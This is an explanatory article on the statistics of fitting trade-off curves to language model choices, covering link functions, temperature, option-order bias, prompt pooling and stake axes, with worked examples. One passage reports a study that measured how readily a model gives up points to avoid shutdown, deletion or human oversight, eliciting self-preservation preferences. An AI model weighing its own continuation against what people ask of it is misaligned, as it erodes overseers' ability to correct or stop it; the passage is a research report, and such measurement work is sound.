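# How the choice of link function and stakes scale affects value trade-off curves fitted to language models

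## What is a value trade-off curve, and what has to be chosen to fit one?

A value trade-off curve shows how a language model weighs two values against each other. Researchers ask the model the same question many times while raising the amount at stake on one side, then fit an S-shaped curve to the proportion of answers that favor that side. The curve crosses one half at the amount where the model gives the two sides equal weight. Biometricians fit the same kind of curve to the share of subjects that respond to each dose of a drug.

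Suppose a user writes that a colleague has told him in confidence that she is about to resign. If he tells the employer today, the company avoids a loss of S dollars. A researcher asks the model what he should do and allows only a one-letter answer, A for telling or B for keeping the confidence. This is a *graded dilemma*, a choice between two values that the researcher presents repeatedly while varying the amount at stake on one side. That amount, here S, is the *stake*.

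Everything else in the prompt has to stay the same. If the colleague also became a closer friend as the loss grew, nobody could tell which difference had changed the answers. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in language models, follows this rule. It varies only the loss that comes from being honest and does not mention the possible benefits of honesty.

Suppose a researcher tries six stakes and asks 50 times at each, in a fresh conversation every time.

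| Stake S | Answers "tell", out of 50 | Choice share | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| $200 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| $400 | 14 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| $800 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| $1,600 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| $3,200 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The *choice share* is the fraction of repeated answers at one stake that favour a given option. It is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of repeats. A share near one half has a standard error of about 0.07 with 50 answers and about 0.22 with five. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models whether a user should accept an electric shock or a wait in return for some number of euros. It repeated each question five times, so its shares can only be multiples of 0.2.

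The last column comes from the *trade-off curve*, the fitted curve that gives the probability of telling as a function of the stake. The curve smooths the shares and estimates values between the tested stakes. The shares pass one half somewhere between $400 and $800, but the researcher tested no stakes between those two. The stake at which the fitted probability is one half, here $582, is the *indifference point*. Papers also call it a switch point, a threshold or a price.

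From there it is a short step to an *exchange rate*: how much of one good the model's choices treat as equal to a given amount of another. In the example, one kept confidence trades against $582 of prevented loss. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case with game tokens and units of environmental benefit. A player with an environmental exchange rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one environmental unit. (There are other routes to such rates; *Utility Engineering* (2025) derives them from utility curves that it fits to the logarithm of quantities.)

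An exchange rate can be given in real units only if the stake is measured in real units. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) studies a case similar to the broken confidence, measuring the share of answers that favour reporting someone at 16 combinations of severity and closeness. Its severity levels are ordered but don't measure amounts. One can still find the level at which the majority answer changes, but "one friendship is worth severity 2.6" has no meaning outside that scale.

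### The general model

Nearly every fit of this kind has the same form:

$$P(\text{choose}) = F(b_0 + b_1 x)$$

Here $x$ is the stake or its logarithm. The expression in brackets is a straight line in $x$, with intercept $b_0$ and *slope* $b_1$, and can take any real value. $F$ maps these values to probabilities between 0 and 1, which gives the curve its S-shape. The *link function* is the inverse of $F$. It turns a choice probability back into the quantity that the researcher assumes is linear in $x$.

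Rodríguez, in *Other Choices of Link*, a chapter of lecture notes on statistics, interprets this formula in a way that suits dilemmas well. Each yes-or-no answer depends on an unobserved continuous quantity, and the answer is yes whenever that quantity exceeds a threshold. For an economist studying whether people buy or rent a home, the quantity would be the difference in utility between buying and renting. For the confidence dilemma, it is the advantage of telling over keeping quiet. That advantage increases linearly with $x$, a random error is added to it, and the answer is A whenever the sum is above zero. Choosing $F$ therefore means assuming a distribution for the random error.

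If the error is as likely to push one way as the other, $F$ is symmetric and $F(0) = 1/2$. The fitted probability is therefore one half exactly where the straight line passes through zero:

$$b_0 + b_1 x = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = -\frac{b_0}{b_1}$$

With an asymmetric $F$ this shortcut fails, because $F(0)$ is some other number. The crossing is then at $x = (F^{-1}(1/2) - b_0)/b_1$.

The curve for the confidence dilemma uses a symmetric link (the logistic one) and the base-10 logarithm of the stake, so $100 enters as 2 and $1,000 as 3. The fit gives $b_0 = -11.976$ and $b_1 = 4.331$, so $x = -b_0/b_1 = 11.976/4.331 = 2.765$, which converts to $10^{2.765} \approx 582$ dollars. Many statistical programs take natural logarithms by default, but raising $e$ instead of 10 to the power 2.765 would wrongly give a price of $16. On a linear axis, $-b_0/b_1$ is already in dollars.

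As Rodríguez points out, the scale of the unobserved quantity is arbitrary. Doubling both the systematic advantage and the random error changes no answer, so $b_0$ and $b_1$ can each be estimated only relative to the size of the error. The indifference point is a ratio of the two coefficients, so the unknown factor cancels. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* makes the same observation about its preference weights. Choices identify the weights only up to a common factor, and the exchange rates do not depend on that factor.

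The indifference point is the stake at which the answers are evenly split, and the slope is how fast the linked probability changes with the stake around that point. Two models can both have an indifference point of $582 even if one goes from almost never telling to almost always telling between $500 and $700, and the other makes the same shift between $50 and $7,000. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) fits a logistic curve of this kind to a different sort of decision, whether a model should act on the evidence it has, and treats the slope ("sensitivity") and the crossing point ("criterion") as separate traits.

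### Maximum likelihood

Many curves would pass near the six choice shares. The usual way to choose one is *maximum likelihood*, which selects the values of $b_0$ and $b_1$ that would make the observed counts most probable.

At $800 the model chose A in 35 of 50 answers. A curve that passes through 0.65 at this stake gives that exact count a probability of about 9 percent. A curve that passes through 0.50 gives it 0.2 percent. Multiplying such probabilities over all six stakes gives the likelihood of a curve. In practice software works with the logarithm of this product, which Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write for repeated answers as

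$$\sum_j \left[\, Y_j \ln p_j + (n_j - Y_j)\ln(1-p_j) \,\right]$$

where $n_j$ is the number of valid answers to question $j$, $Y_j$ the number that chose option A, and $p_j$ the probability according to the curve. A question with 50 answers pulls harder on the curve than a question with five, as it should. Researchers can also enter every answer as a separate 0 or 1 instead of counting first. The estimates come out the same.

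The likelihood also shows how precisely the data determine the curve. For the confidence dilemma, a 95 percent interval for the indifference point runs from about $490 to $690. The interval can become extremely wide when the slope, $b_1$, is close to zero, because calculating the indifference point involves dividing by $b_1$. The interval also assumes that the formula is correct, so it accounts only for random variation in the 50 draws at each stake.

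### Where the variation in the answers comes from

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, mainly because it samples its output at random. It gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit. It divides these scores by a setting called *temperature*, converts the results into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If the score for A is 1 higher than the score for B, and the other tokens have negligible probability, the model produces A in 73 percent of draws at temperature 1, 88 percent at temperature 0.5 and 62 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the higher-scoring token, so every choice share approaches 0 or 1.

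If the two options have equal scores, the model picks A half the time at any temperature. Temperature therefore changes the slope of a trade-off curve but not its indifference point. Buchanan and Foster, who estimate attitudes to financial risk in twelve models, similarly show that temperature scales both of their coefficients and so cancels out of the ratio they care about. This result holds for single-token answers. If a model writes out its reasoning first, random sampling also affects the reasoning, so the indifference point may move.

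If a model's weights are public, its logits give the exact probabilities in one pass, so there is no need to repeat the question. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of seven such models and sampled repeatedly only from the five commercial models, whose internals are hidden.

Option order is more troublesome, because it can move the indifference point. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments labelled A and B, and scored the results from 1, for an even split, to 0, for choosing the same label every time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.84. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and a Gemini Flash Lite model all scored 0.000, so each picked practically the same label every time. The bias shows mainly when the options are nearly equal in value. That is harmless for most uses, but it is a problem for this method because the indifference point is where the options are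 equal in value.

If the $582 crossing in the confidence dilemma is free of any order effect, a bonus of 1 on the logit scale for the option listed first would move it down to about $340 when telling is listed first, and up to about $990 when telling is listed second. Asking every question in both orders corrects for this. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference between the two logit gaps, which cancels the bonus and keeps the preference. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, instead balance the positions across trials, so that the gamble in their money choices appears equally often as option A and as option B.

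Prompt wording is another source of scatter, but a researcher who uses one fixed prompt will not see it. They may report a narrow interval around an estimate that would have been different with another phrasing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes moral judgements in GPT models that were as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. Measuring this scatter requires differently worded prompts, not more repeats of the same one.

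### The first trade-off curves for language models

The method came to language models from research on animals. In an experiment by Elwood and Appel, hermit crabs given electric shocks abandoned poor shells at an average of 15 volts and good shells at an average of 17.7 volts. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of experiment into a text game in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its goal is to get as many points as possible. In one version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", with an intensity that rises from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. In the other version, picking 2 brings pleasure.

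They ran every intensity 50 times at temperature 1, fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers that maximised points, and calculated the switch point as $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a clear switch. It picked 3 in all 50 runs at pain levels 1 and 2, in 15 runs at level 3, in none at level 4, and almost never after that. The majority changes between levels 2 and 3, and the fit estimates the switch point as a single number. Four of the nine models had such a switch in at least one version of the game. Others had none, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which avoided the pain at every level.

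The study also shows that a choice share can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals to play as failures to maximise points. When the game offered "intense" pleasure, Claude 3 Opus refused in 39 of 50 runs and picked 3, the points-maximising option, in the other 11, for a points-maximising share of 22 percent. If they had dropped the refusals, as Buchanan and Foster do with invalid answers, the share would have been 100 percent.

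The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, so its switch points are of historical interest. Keeling and colleagues also wrote that the points would probably shift with the prompt. The procedure is still in use. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with outcomes such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, ranked from 0 to 10. Using the same formula, they put Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch point at 5.15 for restrictions on its capabilities and at 0.49 for shutdown.

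Both studies used the logistic link and put intensity on a linear axis. The confidence dilemma above uses the same link with a logarithmic axis, and *Cash or Comfort?* also displays its euro amounts on a logarithmic scale. Any of these combinations could have been fitted to the counts in the table, and each would give an indifference point. Anyone who wants to use a published exchange rate should therefore check the methods section for the link function and whether the stakes axis was linear or logarithmic.

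## What do logistic, probit and asymmetric links assume?

Every link function depends on an assumption about the random error in a choice. Most statistical software uses the logistic link by default, so researchers can easily adopt its assumption without noticing. Each curve below converts the straight line $z = b_0 + b_1x$ into the probability of choosing one option, here "tell" in the confidence dilemma.

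| Curve | $F(z)$ | Noise that produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | Independent Gumbel noise on the value of both options |
| Probit | $\Phi(z)$ | Gaussian noise on the value of both options |
| Complementary log-log | $1-\exp(-e^{z})$ | Gumbel noise on telling only |
| Log-log | $\exp(-e^{-z})$ | Gumbel noise on keeping quiet only |
| Cauchit | $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(z)$ | Cauchy noise on the value of both options |

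$\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $z$. Ding (2024) points out in *Linear Model and Extensions* that the distribution function of any continuous random variable could be used in place of $\Phi$.

### The noise stories

Suppose telling has value $v_T$ and keeping the confidence has value $v_K$, and every answer adds fresh noise to both, $e_T$ and $e_K$. The model tells whenever $v_T + e_T$ is larger than $v_K + e_K$, so

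$$P(\text{tell}) = \Pr(e_K - e_T < v_T - v_K)$$

The curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two noise terms.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in the 1920s that the noise on each option is Gaussian. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, which gives the probit link. Gaussian noise is a sensible guess if many small, independent influences push each valuation up or down, because such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

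The logistic curve comes from Gumbel noise. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random draws, such as the highest flood in a century, and it has a long tail to the right. When both options carry independent Gumbel noise of equal size, the two skews cancel in the difference, and what remains is the symmetric logistic distribution:

$$P(\text{tell}) = \frac{e^{v_T}}{e^{v_T}+e^{v_K}}$$

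R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise. He started from the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden later built the standard model of consumer choice on the Gumbel version.

If only one option is noisy, nothing cancels the skew of its noise. Gumbel noise on telling alone gives the complementary log-log link, and Gumbel noise on keeping quiet alone gives the log-log link. These are the *asymmetric links*, whose curves approach 0 and 1 at different speeds. Because the median of the noise is 0.367, the complementary log-log curve is at 0.632 when $z = 0$ and reaches one half at $z = -0.367$.

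The complementary log-log curve, $1-\exp(-e^z)$, is also the probability that at least one event happens when events arrive independently and the expected number is $e^z$. It would suit a model that tells as soon as any one of many possible reasons for telling comes up.

Cauchy noise has such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance. Very large errors are common, so the cauchit curve does not get very close to 0 or 1 over an ordinary range of stakes.

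An S-curve can arise from costly information as well as from noise. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) derives one from a decision maker who gathers information about the situation only as far as the benefit justifies the cost. If that cost depends on Shannon entropy, the curve is closely related to logistic choice. If it depends on how sharply behaviour changes between neighbouring situations, the result is a different S-curve. Zhang cites an experiment by Dean and Neligh that counts against the entropy version for human perception, because people found similar stimuli harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones even when the payoffs were the same. So even someone who accepts the costly-information account still has to choose a link.

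### How different are the shapes?

Curve shapes can be compared only after removing differences in position and steepness. In this table, every curve therefore passes through 0.5 at distance 0 and rises from 0.25 to 0.75 over one unit of distance.

| Curve | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Probit | 0.003 | 0.089 | 0.500 | 0.911 | 0.997 |
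| Complementary log-log | 0.029 | 0.134 | 0.500 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Log-log | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.971 |
| Cauchit | 0.078 | 0.148 | 0.500 | 0.852 | 0.922 |

The logistic and probit curves are almost the same. Ding searched numerically for the rescaling that brings them closest together and found a factor of 1.70, at which they never differ by more than 0.009. The same search gives a largest gap of 0.049 for the cauchit and 0.132 for the complementary log-log. The last figure somewhat overstates the difference, because Ding rescaled the curve without shifting it sideways. Allowing a shift as well reduces the gap to about 0.04, which is still four times the gap between logistic and probit.

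This factor matters to anyone who compares slopes across papers. In the confidence dilemma, the logistic fit has a slope of 4.33 and a probit fit to the same counts has a slope of 2.49. The ratio is 1.74, and both curves cross one half at $582. A reader who sees only the two slopes might conclude that the first model is much more decisive, when they come from the same 300 answers. (Other textbooks give other factors. Rodríguez divides logistic coefficients by 1.81, which equalises the variances of the two error distributions instead of minimising the gap between the curves.)

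The logistic and probit links differ only in the tails. After Ding's rescaling, both give a probability of 0.10 at the same stake. Where the probit gives 0.01, the logistic gives 0.019, and where the probit gives 0.001, the logistic gives 0.005. These absolute differences are too small to detect with 50 answers per stake, but they matter when estimating the stake that would bring the probability down to 1 in 1,000.

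### Swapping the labels

A researcher can fit the curve to the share of "tell" answers or to the share of "keep" answers, and the two shares add up to 1. If the link is symmetric, the choice doesn't change the fitted probabilities. Because $1 - F(z) = F(-z)$, swapping the labels only reverses the signs of both coefficients.

An asymmetric link does not have this property. Under the complementary log-log link, the probability of telling is $1-\exp(-e^z)$, so the probability of keeping quiet is $\exp(-e^z)$, which is a log-log curve. Fitting a complementary log-log model to the "tell" answers is therefore equivalent to fitting a log-log model to the "keep" answers, but not to fitting a complementary log-log model to them.

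Here is the effect on the six choice shares from the confidence dilemma, with the stake on a logarithmic axis:

| Fit | Indifference point |
| --- | --- |
| Complementary log-log, fitted to "tell" | $677 |
| Complementary log-log, fitted to "keep" | $500 |
| Logistic, fitted to either | $582 |

The first price is 35 percent higher than the second, although the data and the name of the link are the same. Both asymmetric curves fit the six shares about equally well, so the fit doesn't help in choosing between them. Readers of a paper that reports "a complementary log-log fit" also need to know which answer it coded as 1.

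Anyone who uses an asymmetric link should therefore have a reason for its direction. A good reason would be a mechanism, such as the single trigger described above, together with some evidence that the model works that way. A weaker argument is available for the confidence dilemma. The prompt describes the confidence in the same words every time and only the loss changes, so perhaps only the valuation of the loss is noisy, which would favour the complementary log-log for "tell". This argument is weak because a model's valuation of the same words can vary from one occasion to another.

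### The Weibull curve

Researchers who borrow from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, will often meet the Weibull curve:

$$P = 1-\exp\left[-(S/\alpha)^{\beta}\right]$$

A Weibull fit on a linear axis is the same as a complementary log-log fit on a logarithmic axis. If $x = \ln S$ and the straight line is $z = \beta \ln S - \beta \ln\alpha$, then $e^z = (S/\alpha)^\beta$, and the two formulas are identical.

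The Weibull curve is at 63 percent when $S$ equals the threshold parameter $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is not the indifference point. Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions* illustrates this with an invented experiment on detecting faint patterns. A Weibull fit gives a threshold of 0.0594. A fit with the Quick function, which is the same curve except that its threshold parameter marks the halfway point, gives 0.0402. The likelihoods agree to four decimal places because the two fits differ only in what the parameter means. In the confidence dilemma, the Weibull $\alpha$ for "tell" is $920, while the indifference point on the same curve is $677. The shortcut $-b_0/b_1$ also gives $920, because it finds the indifference point only for symmetric links.

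### Why the logistic is natural for a language model

For people, the noise stories are hypotheses about something that nobody can observe. A language model that answers with a single letter is different, because its random error comes from a known piece of software. Let $u_A$ be the logit of the letter that means telling and $u_B$ the logit of the letter that means keeping quiet. The function that converts logits into probabilities is called softmax. At temperature $T$, and counting only answers that are A or B, it gives

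$$P(A) = \frac{e^{u_A/T}}{e^{u_A/T}+e^{u_B/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/T}}$$

This is exactly the logistic function of the logit difference. Buchanan and Foster express the same fact in McFadden's terms: sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every logit and choosing the highest total. Economists assume this noise model for people, and it is literally true of a single sampled token.

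When the logit difference is a straight line in the stake, $u_A - u_B = c_0 + c_1x$, the trade-off curve has slope $c_1/T$ and intercept $c_0/T$, so temperature cancels out of the indifference point. If the counts for the confidence dilemma were sampled at temperature 1, a rerun at 0.5 should double the slope from 4.33 to 8.66, and the price should stay at $582.

Experiments partly support this. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which had models play a two-player guessing game for money, found that open-weight models' choices became less deterministic as temperature rose. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) estimated how strongly models favour the gamble with the higher expected utility. This sensitivity fell as temperature rose for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a probability above 0.98 that the trend was downward. The result for Claude was inconclusive.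 The experiment could reliably detect only a change in sensitivity of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and even GPT-4o's was about 25.

There is also some evidence for a constant indifference point. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated willingness to pay, which, like the indifference point, is a ratio of coefficients, at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The estimates were generally similar at the two temperatures, although the spread between runs at 0.7 differed a lot from model to model.

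So the logistic link is much better justified for language models than for human subjects. But the argument covers only the last step, from the logit difference to the answer. There are at least three ways a fitted curve can fail to be logistic in the stake.

### The logit difference may not be a straight line

The model's weights, not softmax, determine how the logit difference depends on the stake, and they can produce any function.

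In one version of the game in *Do Language Models Mix?*, Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, chose "Left" in 20.8 percent of its immediate answers when the base prize was $10, 39.8 percent when it was $100, and 24.8 percent when it was $1,000. The corresponding log-odds, −1.34, −0.41 and −1.11, rise and then fall, so no straight line describes them on a linear or logarithmic axis. The $100 case stood out at every temperature the study kept, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

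This game differs from a graded dilemma because its base prize scales every payoff, so a rational player would ignore it. Averaged over the versions of the game, a tenfold increase in the prize moved a model's share by at most 4.4 percentage points. In a dilemma where the stake matters, a strong trend could easily hide a quirk of this size. Still, the quirk suggests that particular round numbers can have effects of their own.

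Studies that use softmax often make its inputs a nonlinear function of the quantities being compared. Marks and Vollberg fit choices between gambles with a value function that has one parameter for curvature and another for the extra weight of losses, and only the resulting values enter the softmax. Buchanan and Foster describe each investment to the model by its expected return and standard deviation. They assume that the logit difference is linear in the expected return and the average squared return, which makes it quadratic in the two numbers given to the model.

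Buchanan and Foster also tested whether preferences change continuously, and the models scored at or near the maximum. This result gives limited support for curve fitting, because the test checks only whether the log-odds change sign somewhere between a worse and a better investment. A model can pass even if its log-odds jump, flatten out or briefly reverse along the way.

With open-weight models, a researcher can test the logistic link directly by plotting the logit difference at every stake. If the points lie on a line, the logistic curve is correct for that prompt. If they don't, a different link might roughly match the data and hide the problem, but the proper fix is to change the function of the stake. With closed models, researchers can usually only approximate this check by computing log-odds from repeated answers.

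### Written reasoning

The second problem arises when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning, $r$, differs from run to run, and so does the logit difference at the answer token, $d(x,r)$. The choice share then estimates an average:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d(x,r)/T}}$$

An average of logistic curves is not in general a logistic curve. In the extreme case, the reasoning fully determines the final letter. The choice share is then the fraction of reasoning texts that end in favour of telling, and the softmax at the last token does not affect the curve's shape. A probit link would be as natural as a logistic one if the conclusion depended on the sum of many small considerations, and so would a complementary log-log link if one alarming thought were enough to decide it.

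Temperature also no longer has a simple role, because it affects the reasoning as well as the final choice. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used language models to simulate shoppers choosing between brands, points out that temperature acts from the first token and so changes the probabilities at the point where the model names a brand.

There is direct evidence that reasoning changes the slope. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations that differed in how much reasoning the models did. Huang used numerical ratings to place each model's stance on each dilemma on a scale from −1 to 1, then fitted a logistic curve to predict the model's yes-or-no answers from its stance. The width of the transition, which is the inverse of the slope, ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. At a width of 0.03, the probability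 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 0.13 of the scale. At 0.95, a model with the most extreme stance would choose the matching answer only 74 percent of the time.

All of these runs used temperature 1, so temperature cannot explain a thirtyfold difference. Huang checked an open-weight model and confirmed that the sampling temperature was about 1 while the width was 0.27 to 0.30, and that the width halved when the model deliberated first. These results are consistent with the softmax argument, because temperature divides a slope that also depends on the model and its reasoning. A shallow trade-off curve is therefore not a sign of a high temperature, and slopes measured with and without reasoning are not comparable.

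### Averaging over prompts

Researchers who ask a question in several wordings may pool the answers and fit a single curve. If the wordings have different indifference points, the pooled curve is flatter than the curve for any one of them.

Suppose every wording has a logistic curve with the same slope $b$, and the indifference points follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, measured on the stakes axis. There is no exact formula for the average curve, but the factor of 1.7 gives a good approximation. First replace each logistic curve with its probit twin, $\Phi(b(x-m_j)/1.7)$. This amounts to Gaussian noise with standard deviation $1.7/b$ on the stakes axis. The spread between wordings adds more Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $s$. Variances of independent noise add up, so the pooled curve is

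$$\Phi\left(\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{(1.7/b)^2+s^2}}\right)$$

Translating this back into a logistic curve, with $1.7^2\approx2.9$, gives a slope of about

$$b_{\text{pooled}} \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{1+b^2s^2/2.9}}$$

With $b=4.33$, as in the confidence dilemma, the pooled slope is 3.44 if the thresholds for different wordings typically differ from the middle one by a factor of two ($s$ is about 0.3 on the base-10 logarithmic axis). The slope falls to 1.58 if they typically differ by a factor of ten ($s=1$). However large $b$ is, the pooled slope cannot exceed roughly $1.7/s$. A model whose choice switches abruptly at a threshold within each wording would still produce a smooth, gentle S-curve if that threshold varied between wordings. Someone who saw only the pooled curve would wrongly conclude that the model is undecided over a wide range of stakes.

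Huang found that changing the answer word or the order of the options could shift the indifference point by up to about 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1.

Under these assumptions, the pooled indifference point stays at $m$, the middle of the separate ones, because the spread is symmetric. If a few wordings have very high thresholds, the pooled curve acquires a long upper tail and may seem to need an asymmetric link, even though the curve for each wording is logistic. If there are only two wordings and their thresholds are far apart, the pooled curve rises in two steps with a plateau near one half. Fitting each wording separately, or giving each its own intercept in a joint model, avoids these problems.

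### Are the links equivalent in practice?

Many statisticians regard the choice of link as a matter of taste. Gündüz and Fokoué (2015) defend this view in *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* and quote the mathematician William Feller in support. Feller objected to a large literature that treated logistic growth as a law of nature. He argued that the normal, Cauchy and other distributions fit the same data as well or better, and that the logistic "plays no distinguished role whatever" among them.

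Their own evidence is about prediction. They call two links concordant if their predicted probabilities always fall on the same side of one half, and equivalent if they give about the same proportion of wrong predictions on new cases. In 10,000 random splits of a diabetes data set, the average error was 25 percent for the logistic, probit and complementary log-log links, and 26 percent for the cauchit. Ding reports a similar result for 100 simulated cases, with 14 wrong predictions each for the logistic and probit and 13 for the complementary log-log.

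The links were not equivalent on a data set of 4,601 emails with 57 variables, where Gündüz and Fokoué found average errors from 7 percent for the cauchit to 13 percent for the complementary log-log. A graded dilemma has only one variable, the stake, so it belongs with the simpler cases where the links are equivalent.

The link therefore hardly matters for predicting which option a model will usually choose at a stake within the tested range. Logistic and probit are also interchangeable for estimating the choice share, at least between 0.1 and 0.9, where Rodríguez notes that the two transformations are almost linear functions of each other. Feller's complaint applies fully to answers that follow written reasoning or come from a pool of prompts, but it is weaker for single-token answers, because softmax gives the logistic a special role there.

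Curves that predict the same majority answers can still give different exchange rates. For the confidence dilemma, the logistic curve and the two complementary log-log curves cross one half at $582, $677 and $500. The researcher tested no stakes between $400 and $800, where all three crossings lie, so the curves predict the same majority answer at all six tested stakes and are identical by the standard of concordance. Their exchange rates for a confidence differ by as much as $177.

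## Should stakes be measured on a linear or a logarithmic axis?

The $x$ in a trade-off curve can be the stake itself (a linear axis) or its logarithm (a logarithmic axis). This choice can move the indifference point more than the choice of link function does. Experiments on language models have not shown either axis to be better in general.

### What each axis assumes

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the other answer. With a logistic link, the two axes imply different formulas for the odds of acting:

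$$\text{linear: } \frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\,b_0+b_1S} \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic: } \frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{S}{S_{50}}\right)^{b_1}$$

Here $S_{50}$ is the indifference point, and the logarithm is natural. On a linear axis, every added dollar multiplies the odds by the same factor, so going from $5 to $10 has the same effect as going from $1,005 to $1,010. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling multiplies the odds by the same factor, so going from $5 to $10 has the same effect as going from $1,000 to $2,000, and going from $1,005 to $1,010 has almost no effect.

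A logarithmic axis might be right for two different reasons. The first is diminishing value, where each further dollar affects the model's choice less than the one before. The second is proportional noise. Suppose a model values money in strict proportion to the amount, but its estimate of every amount is off by a random percentage. It acts when $S e^{\varepsilon} > c$, where $S$ is the amount at stake in dollars, $c$ is the dollar value of the other option, and $\varepsilon$ is the random error. Taking logarithms gives $\ln S + \varepsilon > \ln c$, which is linear in $\ln S$ with added noise. The model's choices therefore follow an S-curve on a logarithmic axis, even though it values every dollar equally. So a good fit on a logarithmic axis does not prove that each additional dollar has less value to the model.

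The two axes give similar results over a narrow range of stakes. The point halfway between $500 and $700 is $600 on a linear axis and $592 on a logarithmic axis. The choice starts to matter when the tested stakes span a factor of ten or more, as they often do when a researcher does not know in advance where the model will switch.

### Units and zero

Converting the stakes from dollars to cents changes neither the fitted probabilities nor the amount of money at the indifference point on either axis. On a linear axis, the slope becomes 100 times smaller, while on a logarithmic axis, the slope stays the same and the intercept changes to compensate. A small advantage of the logarithmic axis is that its slope has no unit, so researchers can compare a slope for euros with a slope for minutes.

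Unlike a linear axis, a logarithmic axis needs a true zero, because it shows ratios, and ratios depend on where zero is. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68.

(All of this is about numbers in the researcher's data set. Whether a model gives the same answers when the *prompt* uses different units is an empirical question, which comes up again below.)

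A stake of zero causes problems on both axes. A logarithmic fit cannot include it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the slope is positive, the fitted curve approaches a probability of 0 as the stake shrinks, which amounts to assuming that the model never acts when nothing is at stake. A linear fit can include a zero stake, and it predicts a share of $F(b_0)$ there even if nobody tested it. That prediction may be absurdly large, because nothing in the formula forces it to be small.

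A common workaround is to use $\ln(S+1)$ instead of $\ln S$. This allows stakes of zero, but the result depends on the unit. With stakes in dollars, the step from $0 to $1 is exactly as long as the step from $1 to $3. With the same stakes in cents, the first step is more than four times as long as the second. The added constant determines where the axis changes from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic, so its value should be justified in real units.

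It is usually better to ask the question at zero stakes too, leave those answers out of a logarithmic fit, and report them next to the curve. If a model acts in 15 of 100 runs with nothing at stake, a plain logarithmic curve would hide that.

### A worked example

The following data are invented. A model has to decide whether an assistant should interrupt its user's dinner to prevent a loss of $S$ dollars. The researcher asks the model 100 times at each of seven values of $S$, then fits one logistic curve with $S$ on a linear axis and another with $S$ on a logarithmic axis.

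| Stake | Observed share for acting | Logarithmic fit | Linear fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| $2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| $4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| $8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| $16 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| $32 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| $64 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The indifference point is $8.00 with the logarithmic fit and $13.30 with the linear fit, so an undisturbed dinner appears 66 percent more valuable to the model with the linear fit.

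The *deviance*, a measure of the distance between the observed shares and the fitted curve, is about 0.01 for the logarithmic fit and 63 for the linear one. Seven shares and two coefficients leave 5 degrees of freedom, so sampling noise alone would produce a deviance of around 5 and only rarely one above 11. The linear curve is clearly wrong. (The logarithmic fit is better than any real data would allow, which is what one gets from invented counts.)

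The linear estimate is too high, not just imprecise, because a straight line has only one slope and the log-odds don't rise at a constant rate per dollar. The log-odds of the observed shares are −2.94 at $1, 0 at $8 and +2.94 at $64, so they rise as much over the first $7 as over the next $56. The fitted slope of 0.112 per dollar is much too shallow for the low stakes and too steep for the high ones.

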